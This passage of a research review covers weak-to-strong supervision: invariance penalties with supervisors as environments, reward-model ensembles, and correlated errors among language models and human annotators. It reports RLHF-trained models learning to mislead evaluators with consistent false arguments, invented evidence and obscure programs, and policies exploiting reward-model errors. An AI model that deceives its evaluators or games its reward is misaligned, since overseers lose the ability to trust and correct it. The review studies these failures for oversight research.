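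Human judges also preferred the full method to standard training on all three tasks. It beat direct preference optimization on helpfulness and summaries but was about equal to it on harmful requests. Its advantage over standard training was generally larger on unfamiliar data.

These results show that a variance penalty can help in a realistic alignment task. However, they are weak evidence about annotator error, because the groups consist of conversations rather than annotators. One reward model, trained on all the annotators' comparisons, scores both groups. If the annotators favoured confident answers, the reward model would probably score them higher, and the chatbot could equalize its returns by sounding confident in both groups.

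### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models that score the same answers is a closer analogue to a panel of supervisors. A chatbot trained against a single reward model may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. With several reward models, a developer can score each answer by its lowest reward, or by its average reward minus a penalty for variance across the models. Taking the lowest reward protects against the worst case, as group DRO does, but the worst case is chosen separately for each answer.

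Suppose three reward models score the following answers.

| Answer | True quality | Rewards | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor answer that fools one model | 2 | 14, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Poor answer that fools all three | 2 | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

Ranking answers by their lowest reward puts the good answer above the one that only one model overrates, while ranking by average reward does not. But the lowest reward still selects the answer that all three models overrate. A variance penalty doesn't help with that answer either, because all three models give it the same reward.

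The experimental evidence fits this example. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. In tests that sampled many answers and chose the one with the best score, both kinds of cautious scoring nearly eliminated exploitation of the reward models' errors. In reinforcement learning, cautious scoring reduced this exploitation, and combining it with a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

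Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and that they worked best when their members had separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in fine-tuning. This greater diversity reduced the exploitation of reward errors, but chatbots could still exploit errors common to the whole ensemble, such as a preference for answers formatted as lists.

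### A direct test

None of these experiments trains a student with IRM, V-REx or group DRO using weak supervisors as the environments. Zhang and colleagues keep the annotators separate but simulate them, and Zheng and colleagues penalize variance between groups of conversations. Jeon and colleagues have the closest setup because they keep each supervisor's predictions separate and know the correct labels, but their method favours the supervisors that are easiest to fit.

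A direct test could use much of the same setup. A researcher would choose a task with known answers, have about six weak models label the same items, and hide the correct labels from the student. To find out which errors each method removes, the researcher would plant biases in the supervisors' labels under four conditions:

| Condition | Planted difference between supervisors | Prediction for IRM from the earlier derivation |
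|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | All favour long answers, to different degrees | Better than pooled training |
| Shared | All favour confident answers equally | No better than pooled training |
| Private | Each favours a different irrelevant feature equally strongly | About the same as pooled training |
| Unequal competence | Some follow the correct answer less closely | Worse than pooled training, or collapse |

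The most informative version would combine a length bias of varying strength with small differences in competence, since real supervisors are likely to have both. The researcher could then gradually increase the differences in competence to find where IRM stops being useful. For group DRO and V-REx, each condition would be worth running with and without subtracting the supervisors' noise floors.

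The comparison should include majority voting, RAVEN, and a student trained only on the best supervisor's labels, because pooled training alone would be too weak a baseline. Another useful control would be to shuffle the supervisors' names separately for each item, which keeps the labels but removes the information about who gave them. If IRM still did better than pooled training after the shuffle, its advantage would come from some other effect of the penalty, such as making the student less confident.

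Besides overall accuracy, the researcher should measure accuracy on items where a planted bias points to the wrong answer, and how often the student repeats an error that all the supervisors make. Pretraining might help the student avoid some of these shared errors, so the shared-error rate after pooled training is the right baseline for IRM. If IRM reduced shared errors below that rate, the improvement could not come from differences between the supervisors' labels.

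A first version could follow Jeon and colleagues, who trained only a linear classifier on fixed image features. It would take little compute, because a researcher could save the features and the supervisors' labels once and reuse them for every method. A second version could use Zhang and colleagues' crowd data, which include both real human errors and expert labels.

The crowd data would be a harder test, because the workers labelled different sentences and each labelled only a few. If a worker is wrong on a quarter of 359 sentences, the standard error of the measured error rate is about 2.3 percentage points. In the earlier two-feature example, differences of half a percentage point between three environments were enough for a strict IRMv1 penalty to rule out every useful student. With 47 workers, the researcher would probably need to use a weak penalty or group similar workers into larger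 environments.

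## How often language models make the same mistakes

Planting biases in supervisors' labels would show how each method responds to a known error, but not which errors real supervisors share. When the supervisors are language models, researchers can ask many models the same questions and compare their mistakes. The overlap they find depends partly on how they measure it.

### Measures of shared error

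Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of them. At 50% accuracy, that figure is 50%. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

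Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models err on exactly the same questions. For equally accurate models, it equals the ordinary correlation between their errors, with each mistake coded as 1 and each correct answer as 0.

On multiple-choice questions, two models can also be wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore take the questions that both models get wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a score called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as error consistency, but $c_{\text{obs}}$ becomes the probability that the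 models would give the same answer if each drew one from its own stated probabilities. The expected agreement on questions with $n$ options is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option.

The table compares the measures for two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions and fully confident in every answer.

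| Pattern of errors | Same answer | Error consistency | Same answer when both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with random wrong answers | 65% | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Independent, but identical when both are wrong | 68% | 0 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Same questions, always different wrong answers | 80% | 1 | 0% | 0.42 |
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

How often two models agree when both are wrong doesn't depend on how often both are wrong, as the second row shows. With yes-or-no labels, two wrong models always give the same answer, so this measure can't be used. For numerical answers, researchers usually correlate the models' signed errors (each model's answer minus the correct one).

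### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues studied 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would have produced agreement rates of 13% and 33%. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

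Using models from different companies helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, and about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effects were closer in size: 6.6 points for a shared developer, 7.6 for a shared architecture and 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

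They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and subtracted human ratings to get each model's error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating shifts every model's error in the same direction.

### Capability, judging and weak-to-strong training

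Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Models also tend to give higher grades to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. After adjustment for accuracy, every judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the models it graded, with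 coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason on HELM, where judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Goel and colleagues trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes initially differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between the models, so the gap may account for most of the raw relationship.

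On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, the supervisors had 79.2%, and the students trained on the supervisors' labels reached 82.5%. Students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%, so the performance gap recovered was about 0.46. Some of the improvement seems to have come from knowledge that only the supervisor had. On test items that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. A student that combined everything both models knew would have reached 89.2%, so the usual ceiling of 86.3% may be too low. This suggests choosing a panel of supervisors that differ from the student as well as from each other.

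### Correlated forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training raised the mean to 0.78. For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier work.

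The 0.77 partly reflects luck in the outcomes. If every question were a fair coin toss and two forecasters each answered 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. This is because both errors depend on the same outcome, even though the forecasters' judgements have nothing in common beyond the correct probability.

Luck can't explain all of the correlation between the models' errors. The models' mean squared error was about 0.175, and the Metaculus community's was 0.084, so at most 0.084 of the models' error was unavoidable. Subtracting 0.084 from both the shared and the total error still leaves a correlation of about 0.5, some of which may reflect information that the community had and the models lacked.

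More recent forecasting studies also find little diversity. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had a correlation of 0.943. This is the correlation between forecasts rather than errors, and good forecasters ought to agree to some extent. But averaging the seven models' forecasts barely improved on the typical model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in the best combination of forecasters. It ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

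Estimates of fixed quantities avoid the problem of luck. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large had an error of 1. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for two answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. When copies of a model debated, their answers became much more alike, but their shared error stayed almost unchanged.

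### How many independent supervisors a panel is worth

These correlations set a limit on what averaging can achieve. Suppose $m$ supervisors each have errors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has an error correlation of $r$. The squared error of their average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big(m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2\big)=\sigma^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\Big)$$

Independent supervisors would have a squared error of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of supervisors, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for survey samples:

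$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With $r=0.77$, ten supervisors are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and averaging them leaves 79% of one supervisor's squared error. Adding more supervisors cannot raise the effective number above $1/r$, which is also about 1.3.

Several studies from 2026 apply the formula to panels of language models that judge answers or label data. The table also includes Spiro's forecasters for comparison.

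| Panel | Size | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Limit, $1/r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Judges of product labels for online shops (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
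| Three forecasters (Spiro) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, less than one such item would be expected. A majority vote of the models was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

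Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which reached 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote. This is unsurprising when supervisors share so many errors. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

The evidence on model families is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the mean correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.

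Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that stronger judges had more correlated errors. On 400 comparisons of two answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, and the ten open-weight judges averaged 63%. Weak supervisors' errors may therefore be less correlated than those of the strongest models. But some of this difference is probably due to noise, which lowers the correlation without removing the underlying biases.

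Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number of independent judges, because pairs of one frontier and one open-weight judge had an average correlation of 0.07. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges counted as 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. The effective number measures how far errors cancel, so a panel of independent but poor judges can still be less accurate than a few good ones.

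The formula also leaves out any bias that is the same on every item, because calculating a correlation subtracts each model's average error. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging the models' predictions leaves their mean bias in place, however low the correlation between the rest of their errors.

### Wrong answer keys and tempting answers

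A mistake in the answer key makes two correct models look wrong together. For yes-or-no labels, suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the key is wrong and two supervisors each err independently on a share $p$ of items. Their apparent errors then have a covariance of

$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(1-2p)^2$$

although their real errors have none. If 5% of the key were wrong, judges who really erred on 3.3% of items would appear to have 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56. These are the values for the three frontier judges. There is no direct evidence that the reference labels contain that many errors, but a fairly small number could account for the whole correlation.

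Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference labels. The open-weight judges' correlation changed only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is only weak evidence that label errors have little effect on the frontier judges' correlation, because wrong labels matter most when real mistakes are rare. If 3% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, two independent judges appear to have a correlation of less than 0.01 when both are 63% accurate, but 0.33 when both are 95% accurate. Errors in answer keys could therefore account for part of the trend that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

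Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain every result. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the three frontier judges had 71% accuracy and a correlation of 0.60. By the same calculation, about 24% of the key would have to be wrong, which seems too much unless the judges apply a different standard from the annotators. On the estimation questions, an audit by Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average errors only slightly.

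Multiple-choice questions can also have one especially tempting wrong option, which two unrelated models would both choose more often than random guessing predicts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates and corrects for this effect on each question, using the wrong answers of other models. After the correction, shared failure among 38 models on ten benchmarks was still about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Some of this may come from questions that are hard for every model, which the correction doesn't fully account for.

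A tempting wrong answer is a problem for a student whatever its cause, because the student can learn the mistake from every supervisor. The correction matters when a developer wants to know whether two models are unusually alike. Tieman and Markou found that shared failure was lower (about 0.09, compared with 0.17) for the pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts had the least structure in common. They measured the common structure by compressing the answers together, which requires no correct labels. A developer could use this test to choose supervisors, although the association was modest.

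### Correlation and the kind of error

A high error correlation limits averaging but doesn't necessarily limit invariance methods. The earlier supervisors with scores $a+0.5b+c$ and $a+1.5b+c$ have an error correlation of 0.87, as does another pair with scores $a+0.39b_1+c$ and $a+0.39b_2+c$. IRM reduces the error of pooled training from 2 to 1 for the first pair, but makes no difference for the second, where the biases that differ are private to each supervisor. A single correlation is therefore not enough to distinguish a shared error from one whose strength varies between supervisors.

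The estimation data show a real bias whose strength varies between models. All 15 models' estimates were skewed towards about one million, so they were too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. When the true answer rose by one order of magnitude, the models' estimates rose by between 0.52 and 0.79 orders of magnitude. This bias is a weakened response to the truth itself, so IRM's invariance penalty would tend to suppress the truth instead of just removing the bias, as it did when one supervisor's score was $a$ and the other's was $0.5a$.

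This pull also accounted for only about 17% of the question-to-question variation in a typical model's average error. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, the correlation between different models' average errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69. They could not determine how much of the remainder was equally strong in every model.

Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often all the members of a panel are wrong together, as Chen (2026) proves for panels of three or more in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose three supervisors each err on 20% of items, and every pair errs together on 4%, as they would if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of items.

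Models can all fail on the same problem more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on 5.2% of them, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. This result rests on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would also raise the rate. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing their labels would still have shown a disagreement.

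All these studies use questions with known answers, whereas developers need weak supervision most for tasks that nobody can check reliably. Correlations vary even among benchmarks: the ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges on general comparisons but 2.9 on the safety data. On harder tasks, supervisors might guess more, which would make their errors less alike, or they might all accept the same persuasive but wrong argument. A developer can measure how often supervisors make the same mistakes only on a sample with correct labels, and supervisors may be least likely to be misled together on the items that are easiest to check.

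## How often human annotators make the same mistakes

A developer who worries that language models share too many errors might use human annotators instead. Measurements on human forecasters don't support the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for the correlation between their errors. If that range were right, the errors of his three models would be three to five times more correlated than people's.

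### Forecasters

Spiro attributes the range to a 2014 article by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on crowds of selected experts. An earlier manuscript, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), reports how much averaging reduces error, but not how strongly errors correlate. For each question, the researchers divided the error of the group's average by the average error of its members. Averaging reduced error by 37% in 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and by 21% in about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists.

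These gains imply fairly high correlations. Suppose each person's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both normally distributed. With a few dozen people per question, a gain of 37% then corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.5, and a gain of 21% to about 0.8. Correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 would have given gains between a half and two-thirds. This inference is rough because real errors are often not normally distributed.

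The economists' forecasts came from a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey. According to the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the 2014 article used a survey from the same bank. Diebold, Mora and Shin's *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2025) estimated the error correlation directly from this survey, using forecasts from 1968 to 2023. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. The paper also proves that the estimate equals the average covariance of the errors divided by their average variance, so it doesn't require every pair of forecasters to be equally correlated.

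The effective-number formula implies that 40 such economists forecasting one quarter ahead are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Averaging the forecasts of five economists lowers the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, and averaging those of fifteen lowers it by only 18% and 39%.

As with Spiro's models, part of this correlation comes from bad luck, such as a recession nobody could have foreseen. Diebold and colleagues also point out that economists rely on much of the same information. The laboratory estimates concern facts that don't depend on future events, so the figure of about 0.5 is probably a better estimate for people who label data.

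The manuscript also has some evidence on differences in competence, which can ruin an invariance method. The economist who was most accurate in one period beat the average forecaster by only 15% in the next, a smaller gain than from averaging the whole panel's forecasts. One economist who topped a Wall Street Journal ranking for the second half of 2005 came 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation out of roughly 50 in the following six months. The economists may therefore have been fairly similar in skill, although luck would also hide real differences. Averaging the forecasts of the previous period's three most accurate economists gave a gain of 25%, better than using the single best economist or the whole panel, but choosing the three required knowing that period's outcomes.

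### Annotators as environments

Treating each annotator as an environment makes sense only if annotators differ in ways that a model can learn. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this with BERT on OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and MNLI (the sentence pairs from the earlier group DRO benchmarks). In all three datasets, crowd workers wrote the examples, and a few workers wrote most of them.

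Giving the model each annotator's identity as an extra input raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

They then trained the model to recognise the five most productive annotators from the text alone. It did this well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but scored below 0.5 on MNLI. On OpenBookQA it had an F1 of 0.8 for the most productive annotator, who wrote 24% of the examples.

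In the last experiment, they tested the model on examples from annotators whose work it had not seen in training. They held out five groups of five less productive annotators from each dataset and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. On the other two datasets, it was lower for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

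Geva and colleagues tested whether a new annotator's questions were just harder. They held out each of the most productive annotators in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which wouldn't happen if the questions were just difficult. It hardly changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and less dominated by a few annotators.

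These annotators behave like environments, but they are more like the countries in the cow example than like weak supervisors, because they differed in the questions they wrote and the experiments treat their answers as correct. The results also show that a model can often identify an annotator without being given the annotator's name, which is another reason to have all the supervisors label the same items.

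### Biases that groups of annotators share

In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) studied a large number of Wikipedia comments, each judged by about ten annotators for personal attacks, aggression or toxicity. They compared groups of annotators on comments that both groups had labelled.

| Share of comments flagged | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers | Women | Men | Over 30 | Under 30 |
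|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | 20.0% | 14.4% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Aggression | 23.2% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 17.7% | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Toxicity | 16.9% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 12.1% | 15.1% | 12.5% |

The differences have the same direction in every row, which suggests that combining annotators by language or age is a practical way to build environments when each person labels only a few items. In a further analysis, age had a significant effect on annotators' estimated error rates in all three datasets, and language did in most comparisons. Education had no significant effect.

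It is less clear what an invariance method should do with these groups. If native speakers are just stricter, the difference is a bias of varying strength, and removing it might help. But native speakers may also catch insults that non-native speakers miss, in which case their labels are more accurate and IRM would tend to suppress the correct signal.

Liu and colleagues could not measure how often annotators make the same mistakes, because they had no correct answers and used the majority vote instead. If every annotator misses a veiled insult, they all count as right, and an annotator who alone notices it counts as wrong. The study can therefore detect biases that differ between groups, but not errors that all the annotators share.

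### Mistakes that nearly everyone makes

Some errors are so common that adding annotators makes them look more certain. If most people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a larger panel will only give the wrong answer more reliably. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

A large majority is some evidence that an answer is right, but how strong that evidence is depends on the subject. *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship took many forms. A developer who wanted to use agreement as a measure of confidence would therefore have to calibrate it on items from the same domain with known answers.

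Numerical estimates have a similar problem. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the distribution of people's estimates is usually skewed, which is strong evidence of bias. The paper concludes that errors cancelling out can't be the general explanation for why crowds are accurate.

The shared mistakes most relevant to AI supervision are those that a model learns to cause. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied these in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rewards that imitated human judgement. One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answers, and the other was to write programs. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to decide whether the outputs were correct,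 allowing them three minutes per question and ten per program.

Training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people were wrong overall, and how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluators who made more errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
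| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The last column matters most for a panel of supervisors. Most evaluators became worse in the same direction, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. Nor was it due to laziness, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

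The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

After this kind of training, a majority vote can accept more wrong answers than a single person would. Suppose three people judge each answer, their errors are independent, and all wrong answers are equally convincing. The majority accepts about 37% of wrong answers if each person accepts 41.0%, but 72% if each person accepts 65.1%.

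The errors were probably not independent, at least for programs. Different people's judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If people had nothing in common except the truth, the correlation between them would be $0.49^2\approx0.24$. Removing the part that the truth explains leaves a correlation of

$$\frac{0.63-0.49^2}{1-0.49^2}\approx0.51$$

This assumes all evaluators follow the truth about equally well. If correct and incorrect programs are equally common and evaluators are equally good at recognising both, the result equals error consistency.

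Wen and colleagues also found something close to a human simulator. People's judgements correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. A student trained to predict these judgements would fit them better by checking the easy cases than by checking whether the program worked. An invariance penalty could discourage this only if some evaluators relied on easy tests more than others. Those evaluators would probably also be less accurate, which brings back the problem of unequal competence.

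### People compared with models

Only a few of the measures for people and models are similar enough to compare. The table uses the language model results from the previous section, except in the last row, which covers image classifiers.

| Judgement | People | Models | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Diebold and colleagues: 0.58–0.84 | Spiro: 0.77 | Economic quantities for people, yes-or-no events for models |
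| Estimates of quantities | About 0.5, inferred from Mannes and colleagues | Fortuna and Bertalanič: 0.59 | Different questions, and an indirect figure for people |
| Judging outputs | About 0.51, calculated from Wen and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues: 0.21–0.56 | Programs for people, pairs of answers for models |
| Recognising altered images | Above chance | Higher than for people | Same images and same measure |

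The first three rows give little reason to think that people's errors are several times less correlated than models', but they don't show that the correlations are equal either. A better test of Spiro's claim would calculate how correlated individual Metaculus forecasters' errors are on his 568 questions. This section also includes no studies of how often two people choose the same wrong option, although such studies exist for models.

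The last row is the cleanest comparison. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared ten people with sixteen image networks on pictures reduced to outlines or silhouettes, or given the texture of a different object. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Their errors fell on the same pictures more often than chance would predict, but the networks' errors were even more consistent with each other in all three tests. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this, since people were right on 75% of silhouettes and the networks on 54%. However, all the networks learned from the same photographs, and these networks are far older and narrower than current language models.

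### Mixed panels of people and models

Adding models to a human panel helps most when the two groups make different mistakes. Suppose both groups are large and every member's error has variance 1. Let $r_h$ be the error correlation between two people, $r_m$ between two models and $r_x$ between a person and a model. If models get a total weight of $w$, the squared error of the combined average is

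$$(1-w)^2r_h+2w(1-w)r_x+w^2r_m$$

With $r_h=0.5$ and $r_m=0.6$, people alone have a squared error of 0.5. Weighting people and models equally lowers the error to 0.28 if $r_x=0$, but raises it to 0.53 if $r_x=0.5$. Giving the models a small weight reduces the error only if $r_x$ is below $r_h$.

In the image tests, error consistency between people and networks was close to zero for outlines and for pictures with conflicting textures. On a panel split between people and networks, the two groups' errors on these images would therefore have been nearly unrelated. This probably doesn't carry over to language models, which learn from human-written text and may pick up people's misconceptions along with their knowledge.

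Spiro found some evidence that human forecasters and models make similar mistakes. He calculated how far the Metaculus community and his models leaned towards "yes" or "no" in each of five subject areas. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of leanings had a correlation of 0.87, but this rests on only five points and was not quite statistically significant. For later questions the correlation was −0.28, based on just 60 questions.

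People who consult a language model before answering could also bring its errors into the human half of the panel. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but the effect was not significant once he accounted for movement towards the actual outcome. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy the models than a crowd worker with a difficult item and a time limit.

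## Choosing penalties and models without clean labels

The developer has to decide how strongly to train against the supervisors' disagreements, and every method here has at least one setting that controls this. IRMv1 and V-REx have penalty weights, $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and with a weight of zero both are the same as pooled training. Group DRO has a step size for updating its weights on the supervisors. At zero the weights stay equal, and at a high value nearly all the weight goes to whichever supervisor the student currently fits worst. With every method, the developer also has to choose when to stop training, because a large student can eventually memorize its labels.

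The effect appears with the earlier supervisors whose scores are $a+0.5b$, $0.8a+1.5b$ and $0.9a+0.5b$, where $a$ is correctness and $b$ is length. The table shows the student that minimizes the IRMv1 objective at several values of $\lambda$. Mismatch is the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisors' scores.

| $\lambda$ | Student | Mismatch with supervisors | True error if length is irrelevant | True error if the correct score is $a+b$ |
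|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90a+0.83b$ | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 1 | $1.04a+0.52b$ | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 10 | $1.03a+0.22b$ | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 100 | $1.00a+0.15b$ | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 200 | about 0 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If length does not matter, the penalty helps a great deal until $\lambda$ reaches about 150, where the best solution abruptly becomes a student that outputs almost nothing. If length matters, any penalty does harm. The developer can't determine which column applies from the supervisors' labels, because they are the same in both cases. The developer can see only the mismatch, which is lowest with no penalty.

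Neural networks add further problems. Qiao and Low note that in practice, when $\lambda$ is above about 100, the IRMv1 loss on a single example oscillates instead of settling. Their group DRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA were well below the published ones, which they took as a sign that their search had missed good settings. They suggest that a good model selection method could matter more than the choice of algorithm.

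### DomainBed's selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalization is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. They compared three such rules in DomainBed:

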